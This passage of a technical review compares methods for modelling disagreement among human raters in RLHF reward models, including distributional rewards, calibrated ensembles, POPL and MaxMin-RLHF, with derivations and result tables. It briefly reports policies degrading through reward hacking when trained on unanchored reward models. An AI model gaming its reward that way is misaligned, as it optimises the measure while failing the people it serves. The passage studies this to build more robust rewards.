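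Recording the strength of each preference removes some of this freedom, although the zero point remains arbitrary. With the cut-offs fixed at 0.5 and 1.5, doubling the scale would turn some predicted ties into slight preferences and worsen the fit.

### Two anchors

Fang and colleagues fix both the scale and the zero with labels on single responses. Imagine that raters also say whether a response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Each question corresponds to a threshold on the score, τ₁ for acceptable and τ₂ for excellent. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of raters whose scores exceed the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals those shares, then

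s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, if 84% of raters find a response at least acceptable and 16% find it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two shares give two equations in two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation, so exactly one pair of values fits.

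The model trains on votes and anchor labels together, with a weight on the anchor term of the loss. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations converge to the true ones, at a rate that depends on the size of the smaller dataset. They trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench and PPE-P, a set of human preferences. The table shows accuracy after training on MultiPref and on HelpSteer3.

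| Model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

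Predicting a variance brought no consistent gain without anchors. With them, accuracy on RewardBench rose by several points, and taking the anchors from Skywork, an existing reward model, gave similar results (82.1% and 82.7%). The gains on human preferences were small, and after training on MultiPref, the plain vote-share model did better than the model in the last row.

The anchored models were also more robust when used as the reward in reinforcement learning. The unanchored mean-and-variance model and the majority-label model soon degraded through reward hacking, as measured by a larger reward model used in place of human judgement.

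### What the variance means when an AI supplies the anchors

In the derivation, q₁ and q₂ are shares of raters. Preference datasets rarely include these shares, so Fang and colleagues took the anchors from Skywork or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The external model gives each response one overall score, and two cut-offs convert that score into the labels.

This changes what the variance measures. A response now gets the same anchor labels every time, so the shares for any one response are all 0 or 1. On their own, these labels push s towards zero, because the best fit is a curve that lies entirely between two thresholds or entirely beyond one of them. Split votes can keep s larger, and so can the small network's inability to predict the external score from the text. A high variance may mean that raters disagree, or that the network cannot predict the judge's score. The scale comes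 from how one AI system spreads its scores, not from how people differ.

The gains in accuracy are similarly ambiguous because anchors from a strong model carry some of its information about which answers are good, which the Bradley-Terry models in the comparison did not have. A fairer test would give those models the same labels in some form. Accuracy on RewardBench also cannot show whether the variances match human disagreement.

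Fang and colleagues report that anchors weakened a strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. This shows the two outputs carry different information, but not that the standard deviation measures disagreement. HelpSteer2 has several human scores for each response, which could supply rough shares for both thresholds and make the variance much easier to interpret.

### Predicted distributions and real ratings

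Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct test by comparing DRM's samples with the individual ratings, from 0 to 4, that HelpSteer2's raters gave each response. One baseline, the "empirical prior", uses the same overall distribution of ratings for every response, and another predicts a single point.

The table reports three distances, and lower is better for each. Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance compare the probabilities score by score and ignore how far apart the scores are.

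| Quality and prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness, empirical prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness, single point | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness, DRM | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness, empirical prior | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness, single point | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

For helpfulness, DRM was closest on every measure. For correctness, it was closest on Wasserstein distance, but the prior, which ignores the response, was closer on the other two measures. DRM could place a response in roughly the right part of the scale, though its probabilities for the individual scores were slightly worse than the prior's.

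Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable because a handful of ratings is a noisy target. If a population divides evenly between two scores and four raters answer, even a perfect prediction of the population's distribution will have an average L1 distance of 0.375 from the observed distribution. The baselines are also easy to beat, since none of them reads the response and predicts either a mean and variance or category probabilities. The result therefore supports predicting a distribution, but it doesn't show that diffusion is the best method.

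Wang and colleagues also checked whether DRM's output had several peaks more often when raters disagreed. They counted an output as multi-peaked if its samples fell into separate regions of the scale. For helpfulness, the output was multi-peaked for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. The figures for correctness were almost identical.

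Multi-peaked outputs become more common as raters disagree more, but more than a third of the responses on which raters nearly agreed also got one. Only about 53% of the responses with multi-peaked outputs had ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43.5% of all responses. Using the presence of several peaks to detect wide disagreement gives an AUROC of about 0.59, which is in the same range as the results on contested pairs, although the two tasks differ.

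With only three to five raters per response, this comparison can be wrong in either direction. The raters may happen to agree about a response that divides the population, in which case some of the 37.6% would be correct. Their scores can also look polarised by chance. Suppose 40% of a population gives a response the middle score, 20% gives each neighbouring score and 10% gives each extreme. That distribution has one peak, but three raters drawn from it leave an unused score between two used ones 40% of the time.

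DRM's spread also reflects the model's own uncertainty. On mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong, discarding the 30% of choices where the top two candidates' score distributions overlapped most raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.0%. This helps catch mistakes, but it also means a wide distribution need not come from differences between raters.

### Several experts instead of one average annotator

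Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) object in *PRISM* that a single score approximates an "average annotator" who may not represent any coherent group. Their reward model, which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset, contains several experts, each a small output head that predicts its own mean and variance. A router sets each expert's weight based on the prompt and any added context. The combined distribution can have as many peaks as there are experts.

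They use differences between the experts' means to represent subjective preference, and the variance within each expert to represent epistemic uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the same kind of output, a variance learned from comparisons, to hidden context. The loss is consistent with both interpretations, because an expert can lower its loss on conflicting votes by raising its variance, whether the conflict comes from unfamiliar text or from people who want different things. The within-expert variance was 25% higher on unfamiliar benchmarks than on familiar data, as epistemic uncertainty should be, but disagreement could also contribute to it.

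The experts specialised on RPR, a dataset where the preferred response changes with the stated criterion, forming groups whose rankings were negatively correlated with each other. PRISM's average accuracy there was 83.2%, against 65.9% for a single Bradley-Terry model. Most of that gap probably comes from the router, which was trained on labels naming the criterion that the single model didn't have, since an earlier mixture model with the same labels reached 82.2%. The disagreement was simulated, because the conflicting labels came from different criteria and not from different people. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning can still reduce the distribution to one number.

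### Whether the same people like both responses

Suppose two populations of raters score responses A and B. In the first, half of the raters like both responses and the other half like neither. In the second, half like only A and the other half like only B. Each response has the same score distribution in both populations, because half of the raters like it. But only raters in the second population care which response they get. If an assistant gave both responses side by side, everyone in the second population would find something they liked, while half of the first would still find nothing.

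A model that predicts a separate distribution for each response cannot distinguish these populations, however accurate the distributions are. It can also predict the wrong votes because it doesn't represent how a rater's scores for the two responses are related. Suppose half of the raters give A a 1 and half give it a 4, while half give B a 2 and half give it a 5.

| Population | First half of raters | Second half of raters | Share preferring B |
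|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and lenient raters | A 1, B 2 | A 4, B 5 | 100% |
| Raters with opposite tastes | A 1, B 5 | A 4, B 2 | 50% |

If the two scores are independent, B wins in three of the four equally likely combinations, so the model predicts 75% in both cases. More ratings would not help, because the distributions are already exact. A model trained on votes could predict the correct 100% for the first population only by giving A and B score ranges that don't overlap, which would hide the difference between strict and lenient raters.

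The correlation term that Zhang and colleagues add partly solves the problem. The true correlation between the two scores is 1 in the first population and −1 in the second. They estimate this correlation from the share of ties, and no rater in either population reports a tie, so their estimate would be zero for both.

PRISM's experts could preserve the link, because each scores both responses. If the model has two equally weighted experts, one for each half of the raters, comparing each expert's score for A with its score for B gives the correct 100% and 50%. But when Zhou and colleagues train the router, they combine every expert's score for the winner with every expert's score for the loser. They argue that several criteria may apply at once and that the mixture gives smoother gradients. In this example, their formula predicts 75% for both populations.

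## Ensembles matched to the split of rater votes

A set of complete reward functions can represent whether the people who like one response also like another, because each function scores every response and so ranks them consistently. A model that predicts a separate distribution of scores for each response lacks this information. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a small weighted set of reward functions whose votes split in the same proportions as the raters' votes. The method needs the vote shares but no record of who cast which vote.

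*Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example with three raters. Two rank A above B above C, and one ranks B above A above C. Two reward functions, one with each ranking, reproduce every vote share if the first has weight 2/3 and the second has weight 1/3. The weighted share for A over B is then 2/3, and the share for either A or B over C is 1.

### Pairwise calibration

Let r₁, …, r_k be the reward functions and α₁, …, α_k their weights, which sum to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, so the ensemble's vote share for A over B is

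p̂(x, A, B) = Σ α_j · 1[r_j(x, A) > r_j(x, B)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Let p* be the share of the whole rater population that prefers A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of responses drawn from the starting policy. An ε of 0.01 means a typical error of ten percentage points. Because the definition uses an average, the same ε would allow an ensemble to be wrong by 40 points on one pair in sixteen and exactly right on the rest.

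A same-data ensemble fails this test on a pair that raters split 60/40 in favour of A. All its members converge to the same gap favouring A, so p̂ is 1 and the squared error is 0.16. In a calibrated ensemble, members with 60% of the weight prefer A and the others prefer B. Only the order of each member's scores matters, so members can have different scales or zero points.

Pairwise calibration is also stricter than the calibration that *RewardUQ* measures, because it compares the ensemble with the raters on each pair separately.

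### Four theorems

If the vote shares for a prompt with m responses come from raters with consistent rankings, a perfectly calibrated ensemble with at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members always exists. For ten responses, the limit is 46 members. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The proof writes each ranking as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per pair of responses. The vote shares that a population can produce are weighted averages of these lists, and some combinations of shares are impossible. For instance, 90% of raters cannot prefer A to B while 90% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 2.7, but any one ranking satisfies at most two of the three preferences. A fast method for finding calibrated ensembles would also give a fast test of whether a combination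 is possible. Known results in optimisation would then turn that test into a fast solution to the minimum feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. (The problem is to put the points of a network in an order that leaves as few arrows as possible pointing backwards.)

An ensemble needs few members to be approximately calibrated. About 1/(4ε) are enough for a mean squared error of ε, however many raters, prompts or responses there are. If k raters are drawn at random, each one's reward function can be given a weight of 1/k. When a share p of the population prefers A, the share among the k raters varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The expected mean squared error over all pairs is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one possible draw does that well. Twenty-five members are enough for an ε of 0.01, and eight are enough for 0.031, a typical error of about 18 percentage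 points. Developers cannot build the ensemble this way, though, because they would need the complete preferences of the raters they drew.

A third theorem deals with extreme ensemble members. Suppose all raters want the same thing but click the wrong button 10% of the time. An ensemble is perfectly calibrated if it gives weight 0.9 to a reward function that always prefers the better response and weight 0.1 to one that always prefers the worse response. A policy trained on the second function would give the worse response every time.

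To find such members, Halpern and colleagues define a disagreement score Φ, the chance that a reward function disagrees with a random rater about a random pair. With Φ_min as the lowest score that any reward function can achieve, a member is an outlier if

Φ > β·Φ_min + (β + 1)√ε

For any β of at least 2, outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight and can be removed in a way that leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))². Their weight is limited because the ensemble's vote share is made up of its members' own votes, so only part of the weight can be far from that share. In the misclick example, ε is 0, Φ_min is 0.1 and the contrarian function scores 0.9. Setting β to 8 puts the threshold at 0.8, so by the theorem the contrarian function can be removed with an error of at most about 0.02. The actual error would be 0.01.

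The guarantee is of little use when raters often disagree. In the HelpSteer2 data that the researchers used, an average of 74% of raters chose the majority's response, so Φ_min is at least 0.26. Predicting 50% for every pair never gives an error above 0.25, so a useful guarantee must be below that. If ε is 0.01, this requires a β above 3.5. The outlier threshold is then above 1, which no disagreement score can reach.

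The last theorem concerns learning from limited data. An ensemble's measured error includes sampling noise because a few votes per pair only estimate the population's share. With four raters on a 60/40 pair, this noise adds 0.6 × 0.4/4 = 0.06 on average, even for a perfect ensemble. It adds the same amount for every ensemble, so the one with the lowest expected measured error is still the best calibrated. Halpern and colleagues bound how far the measured error on N pairs can be from its expected value. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N and grows with the number of members, so small ensembles need less data.

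The bound is very loose as a practical guarantee. For eight linear reward functions on 1,000 text features, its main term falls to 0.1 only after about 2.6 billion comparisons. Neural networks often generalise much better than such worst-case bounds imply, so experiments are needed to show that the method works on new prompts.

### Training on the remaining error

Searching for all the reward functions and weights together would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one member to the ensemble at a time. Here p is the observed vote share of a pair, and g is a reward model's gap r(x, A) − r(x, B).

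1. Fit the first reward model to the vote shares by minimising (p − σ(g))².
2. For every training pair, calculate the residual e = p − p̂, the part of the vote share that the current ensemble gets wrong.
3. Train a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint to minimise (e − σ(g))².
4. Add it to the ensemble, then choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error on the training data.
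5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble has the planned number of members or its error on validation data stops falling.

Step 3 works if each pair enters the data in both orders, even though e can be negative and σ(g) cannot. The sum of the two losses is then smallest when σ(g) is as close as possible to 0.5 + e, so the new member favours whichever response has too few votes in the ensemble. If a pair enters in only one order, the loss pushes down the response listed first, even when e is zero.

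Suppose raters favour A by 60/40 on one pair and 90/10 on another, and the network can fit any target. The table shows how each new member votes and the average squared error after reweighting.

| Member added | Vote on the 60/40 pair | Vote on the 90/10 pair | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | 0.085 |
| Second | B | B | 0.0225 |
| Third | B | A | 0 |

After the first member, A has too many votes on both pairs, so the second member votes for B on both. The best weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, which give A too many votes on the 60/40 pair and too few on the 90/10 pair. The third member therefore votes for B on the 60/40 pair and A on the 90/10 pair, and the final weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 match both splits exactly.

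The procedure does little to teach later members the preferences that all raters share. If raters unanimously prefer A and the ensemble already votes for A, the residual is zero and the new member's target is 0.5. Reweighting can reduce the influence of a member that gets such pairs wrong, but it does not retrain the member. This matters if developers train a separate policy on each reward function, as Halpern and colleagues propose.

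### Results on four datasets

The experiments used eight reward models per dataset, all trained from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Every dataset has several votes per pair, but in PersonalLLM the votes come from ten existing reward models instead of people.

| Dataset | Source of votes | Training prompts | Test prompts | Votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4,791 | 532 | 4.0 | 63% |
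| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 9,402 | 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | People | 729 | 845 | 7.56 | 84% |

Halpern and colleagues compare each ensemble's squared error with a lower bound on the error of any single reward function. A single function also votes for one response in each pair, so its squared error is at least (1 − p)² when a share p of raters chose the majority response. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four members had errors below this bound on all four datasets. The improvement mostly levelled off at around six members.

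The bound is generous in one way, because it assumes that the single function knows the majority's choice on every test pair. In another way it is easy to beat. Two reward functions with opposite rankings and equal weights predict 50% for every pair, whatever the raters think. Their error minus the bound is

(p − 0.5)² − (1 − p)² = p − 0.75

so this uninformative ensemble beats the bound whenever the average majority share is below 75%. If the test pairs resemble the full datasets, it would do so by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2. Beating the bound there doesn't show that an ensemble has learned which pairs divide raters. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are more informative, because predicting 50% everywhere would lose to the bound on both. Reddit TL;DR is the only one of these two with human votes.

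The vote shares are also noisy targets. If four raters voted by coin flip, the majority share would average 69%, which is higher than MultiPref's 63%. MultiPref's lower figure may therefore partly reflect how the researchers converted the ratings into votes. With three to five raters, coin flips would give an average between 69% and 75%, a range that includes HelpSteer2's 74%.

### Reading one reward as a probability

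The bound applies only to a reward function that outputs 0 or 1. On a 60/40 pair, such a function has an error of at least 0.16, whereas a Bradley-Terry model can have zero error if σ(g) is taken as the predicted vote share. The first member of each ensemble is already trained on vote shares with a logistic function, but the test counts only which response it scores higher. Comparing the ensembles with that member's probabilities would show whether the extra members improve the prediction of vote shares.

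Halpern and colleagues explain their choice in an appendix. The Bradley-Terry model treats each vote as a noisy observation of one true reward, but they want to reproduce the split itself. They treat a single reward's output as binary and judge it by regret, which is how much more it disagrees with raters than always choosing the majority's response would. This fits their interest in the policies that the rewards produce, because a single reward ranks A above B even if it predicts a 60/40 split perfectly.

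With three or more responses, a single reward function can also fail to predict vote shares. In the earlier three-response example, where 55 raters put A first and 45 put B first, the fitted Bradley-Terry model has an average squared error of about 0.03 over the three pairs, compared with 0.135 for the best single ranking. Two reward functions weighted 0.55 and 0.45 have no error. But many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a sufficiently flexible Bradley-Terry model could match every vote share in those datasets.

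Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble need not produce policies that answer in the same proportions. For one reward function with gap g, Halpern and colleagues show that the ideal KL-penalised policy, when it gives one of the two responses, gives A with probability

σ(g/β + log(π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 prefer A and B respectively by a gap of 0.5, and β is 0.1. If the starting policy gives both responses equally often, the mixture of trained policies gives A 60% of the time. If it gives B fifty times as often as A, the figure drops to 45%. As β approaches zero, the reward gap dominates and the mixture approaches the ensemble's vote share. The researchers chose a definition based on rewards because including the starting policy would have made the analysis and training more complicated.

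### How much the members differ

To test whether the members had learned different preferences, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 varied responses to each of 50 prompts that the ensemble had not trained on. Each reward model ranked the responses, and the researchers compared the rankings using a normalised Kendall rank correlation, where 0 means random rankings and 1 means identical rankings. For three of the ensembles, the prompts came from the PRISM dataset and often concerned values or controversial topics. The members' rankings differed clearly and were most correlated on Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset.

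A low correlation shows that two models rank responses differently, but noise would also lower the correlation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on identical preferences, and those models also often disagreed about the best response. Comparing the ensemble with models that differ only in their seed would show how much of its variety comes from fitting the residuals.

The sample outputs suggest that the members differ mostly in style and emphasis. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, five members all chose cautious, neutral responses, but one response was a single short sentence and others gave more background. For a question about the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members chose the same response. Style causes much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so the members could be representing the raters accurately. However, the researchers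 picked these prompts by hand, and they selected the best of 100 responses as a stand-in for training a policy on each separate reward. They also did not ask people whether the resulting answers represented their views.

### Populations with identical vote shares

Pairwise votes are not enough to identify the viewpoints in a population. Suppose half of the raters rank A above B above C, and the other half rank C above B above A. Every pair then splits 50/50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common.

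| Population | Vote share on every pair | A is the favourite | B is the favourite | C is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A > B > C, half C > B > A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| All six rankings equally common | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half B > A > C, half C > A > B | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

An ensemble that copies any one of these populations is perfectly calibrated for all of them. If developers train one policy on each reward function with little or no KL penalty, each policy will produce the response that its function scores highest. In the first population, B is no rater's favourite, yet half of the policies trained on a calibrated ensemble could produce it. Developers could not detect this mistake by collecting more pairwise votes.

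Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same vote shares, and they aim only to find one that fits. They note that matching how often people would choose each response from a larger set requires richer data, such as rankings. In the example, asking raters to pick the best of all three responses would distinguish the populations. Two comparisons from the same rater would also help, because everyone who prefers A to B in the first population also prefers B to C, but only a third of those who prefer A to B do so when all six rankings are equally common.

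In a later survey, Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three choices can identify the mix of preferences almost completely under suitable structural conditions. They add that a rater's response time can carry information about the strength of the preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar arguments for comparisons among three responses or other richer feedback when the raters' groups are unknown.

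The same ambiguity affects how opinions combine across prompts. Suppose raters split evenly between short and long answers on one prompt, and between formal and casual answers on another. The votes do not show whether the people who want short answers also want formal ones, so an ensemble can pair these preferences either way and still match the votes. In an extreme case with four votes and two responses per prompt, four equally weighted functions could match every vote share even if each prompt's votes were assigned to them at random. The functions would then represent no consistent viewpoint across prompts, so any consistency must come from how each network generalises.

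Halpern and colleagues do not require each ensemble member to correspond to a particular group, because they think people's preferences depend on context. This is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the overall split, but it is a problem if a user is supposed to choose one policy and rely on it to share their preferences on other topics. Methods that record who cast each vote can address this problem directly.

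### Pareto-optimal preference learning

In *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) also learn a set of complete reward functions or policies without group labels, but they don't fit the set to vote shares. Their method, POPL, treats every comparison as a separate test, which a reward function passes if it ranks the two responses as the rater did. A function is Pareto-optimal, in the usual sense, if no other function passes all the same tests and at least one more.

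The argument for this criterion is that, without noise, a group's own reward function is Pareto-optimal. If the group has compared every pair, any function that passes an additional test from another group must fail one of the group's own. However, many other functions can also be Pareto-optimal. When half of the raters rank A above B above C and the other half rank them in reverse, every pair has votes in both directions. Each of the six possible rankings passes the test in one direction for each pair, so all six are Pareto-optimal, including four that no rater holds.

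POPL searches for these functions with lexicase selection, a method from evolutionary computing. It starts with a pool of random candidates and shuffles the comparisons. It keeps only the candidates that pass the first comparison, then those that also pass the next, and skips any comparison that no remaining candidate passes. The last candidate left goes into a new pool. POPL repeats this with fresh shuffles until the new pool is full, makes small random changes to its candidates, and starts again with that pool.

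On a single pair, this selection step reproduces the vote share. If there are 60 votes for A and 40 for B, a vote for A comes first in 60% of shuffles, so 60% of the selected functions prefer A. This requires a pool that contains both functions that prefer A and functions that prefer B. With many pairs, the selected functions may not match the vote shares, because early comparisons can eliminate the candidates that would pass later ones.

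Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on the same kind of artificial data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, where two groups disagree about responses numbered 0.8 or higher. They used a few comparisons from each group to choose that group's best function from the learned set. POPL's set contained a suitable function for each group, while B-REx, a Bayesian method, served only one group. In a simple navigation task where the groups preferred different doors, POPL again found a policy for each group and the baseline did not. These experiments test more directly than a rank correlation whether a method preserves minority preferences, because the researchers knew the groups' true preferences.

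The language-model experiment used merged helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and changed only the last layer of a reward model based on Llama-2-7b. The table shows how often each method favoured a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt and how accurate it was on helpfulness comparisons. The cautious score is a low percentile of the predicted rewards instead of the usual average.

| Method | Jailbreak rate, usual score | Helpfulness accuracy, usual score | Jailbreak rate, cautious score | Helpfulness accuracy, cautious score |
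|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% | – | – |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed list of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL had the lowest jailbreak rate with the usual score. With the cautious score, the model that predicts probabilities for a fixed list of scores did slightly better than POPL on both measures, so keeping complete reward functions brought no clear advantage. Both scores also reduce the set of reward functions to one number per response, so the experiment tests a safer consensus reward. The conflict came from raters following two different sets of instructions, and the experiment did not check whether the reward functions reproduced the split among raters who followed the same instructions.

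POPL uses random changes and selection instead of gradients. This took under an hour on one graphics processor for a single layer, but random search becomes much harder when it has to adjust a whole network.

### Rewarding or penalising diversity

Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, make disagreement between members an explicit part of the training loss. Their method learns the weights and number of members for an ensemble of text classifiers that have already been trained. It fits the weighted average of the members' probabilities to the raters' labels and adds a term based on

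D = Σ w_k · w_l · ‖f_k − f_l‖₁

where the w's are weights, f_k is member k's predicted distribution, and the double bars measure the total difference between two distributions. A setting chosen on validation data determines whether training rewards or penalises D.

This term, D, distinguishes between ensembles with the same average prediction. Suppose 60% of raters label a post offensive. If two members each predict 60%, their average matches the split and D is zero. If one member predicts 100% with weight 0.6 and the other predicts 0% with weight 0.4, the weighted average is also 60%, but D is 0.96. Rewarding D favours ensembles whose members make opposing predictions, while penalising it favours ensembles whose members all predict the same split. Pairwise calibration doesn't need such a term because each member chooses one option outright, so the ensemble can match a 60/40 split only if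 its members disagree.

On four datasets of abusive or offensive language, the version trained on randomly chosen raters' labels had the lowest cross-entropy and Brier score of the methods tested. On the largest dataset, its cross-entropy was 0.51, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier ensemble. But that earlier ensemble had a slightly lower Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the differences between the predicted and observed label shares, on all four datasets.

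Rewarding disagreement did not always help either. On a small dataset about Brexit where few posts were hateful, one version of the method had a worse cross-entropy when training rewarded D (0.66) than when it penalised D (0.37). On the largest dataset, the choice made almost no difference. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish real differences of interpretation from those caused by sparse or inconsistent labels. They tested only classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so it is unclear whether the diversity term would help reward models, which must rank new responses.

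## Reward models for groups and individual raters

A developer can't tell from anonymous votes which preferences go together, such as a taste for short answers and a taste for formal ones. If each vote carries a code for the rater who cast it, the developer can count how many raters hold each combination of preferences. Suppose that of 100 raters, 45 chose short and formal answers, 45 chose long and casual ones, and 10 chose another combination. The population then has two main viewpoints. If instead each of the four combinations has 25 raters, the two preferences are unrelated. The code doesn't need to reveal a rater's name, age or country.

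### Clustering raters by their choices

One way to use these patterns is to sort raters into clusters and fit a reward model to each cluster. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a chosen number of reward models and alternate two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that rater's choices, and assign the rater to the model that makes them most probable.
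2. Refit each reward model, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, on the choices of its own raters.

Suppose one model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8 to a rater's three choices, and another assigns them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.34 and 0.06, so the rater joins the first cluster. The first choice alone would be much weaker evidence (0.7 against 0.4), which is why the method needs several choices per rater. A rater whose tastes fall between two clusters still has to go into one of them.

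Chakraborty and colleagues justify separate rewards with what they call an impossibility result. Let 80% of raters belong to a majority group, in which 90% prefer A, and 20% to a minority group, in which 10% prefer A. A reward fitted to all the votes predicts a share of

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

for A. This is 16 points from the majority's share and 64 points from the minority's. In general, the distance from a group is (1 − η) times the difference between the groups, where η is the group's share of the raters. The theorem extends this to policies. Each group has an ideal policy, the one that maximises its own reward minus the KL penalty. A policy trained on the pooled reward falls short of that ideal, by the group's own measure, by at least

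C · ε(1 − η)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and C is a positive constant that depends on the reward model's features, the policy and the KL penalty. (The proof sketch squares the reward mismatch, which seems to support only ε²(1 − η)², but the bound is positive either way.)

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this. No single policy can be ideal for two groups whose ideal policies differ, however many reward models are used to train it. Separate rewards only let a developer decide how to divide the shortfall between the groups.

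### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty and colleagues divide it by an egalitarian rule. They train one policy to maximise

min over groups u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

Suppose group 1 values A at 1 and B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. A policy that answers A with probability p and B otherwise gives group 1 an average reward of p and group 2 an average of 1 − p. Without a KL penalty, the max-min objective maximizes the lower of these two averages, so the best policy has p = 0.5, even if group 1 contains 80% of the raters. If both groups value a compromise C at 0.6, the best policy always answers C. The objective therefore protects small groups, but the resulting policy does not preserve the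 vote share and may not keep both sides' answers.

It also requires scores that are comparable across groups, which votes do not provide. Adding 0.5 to all of group 2's scores leaves every predicted vote unchanged but changes the best mixture of A and B from 50% A to 75% A, because group 2 now looks better off.

The first experiment used GPT-2 and film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews, and a simulated minority of 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward, the policy wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Each group was nearly indifferent to the other's criterion, so the conflict was easy to resolve.

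The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated raters from two groups with different preferences. The clustering step assigned every rater to the correct group after four rounds. The table shows results for one pair of groups. Accuracy is how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. Win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's.

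| Training | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

As group 2 shrinks, the single reward model comes to predict that group's choices less accurately than chance. The policy results are less certain because they come from 50 test prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 points. The clustering test used groups of equal size, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison for max-min.

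### A hidden vector for each user

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the clusters with a continuous description of each user. Variational preference learning (VPL) represents a user by a hidden vector z, a list of numbers that nobody observes directly, and scores responses with a reward r(x, y, z) that depends on z.

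The method keeps a probability distribution over z, because a few choices leave room for doubt. To see how choices reduce that doubt, suppose there are two equally common types of user. One picks the detailed answer 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. After a user picks one detailed answer, the chance that they belong to the first type is 80%. After three in a row, it is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%. VPL trains a network, the encoder, to make this kind of update for a vector with many dimensions. The encoder reads a user's recorded choices D and outputs a normal distribution q(z | D). Training maximises

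average of log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z)) − w · KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

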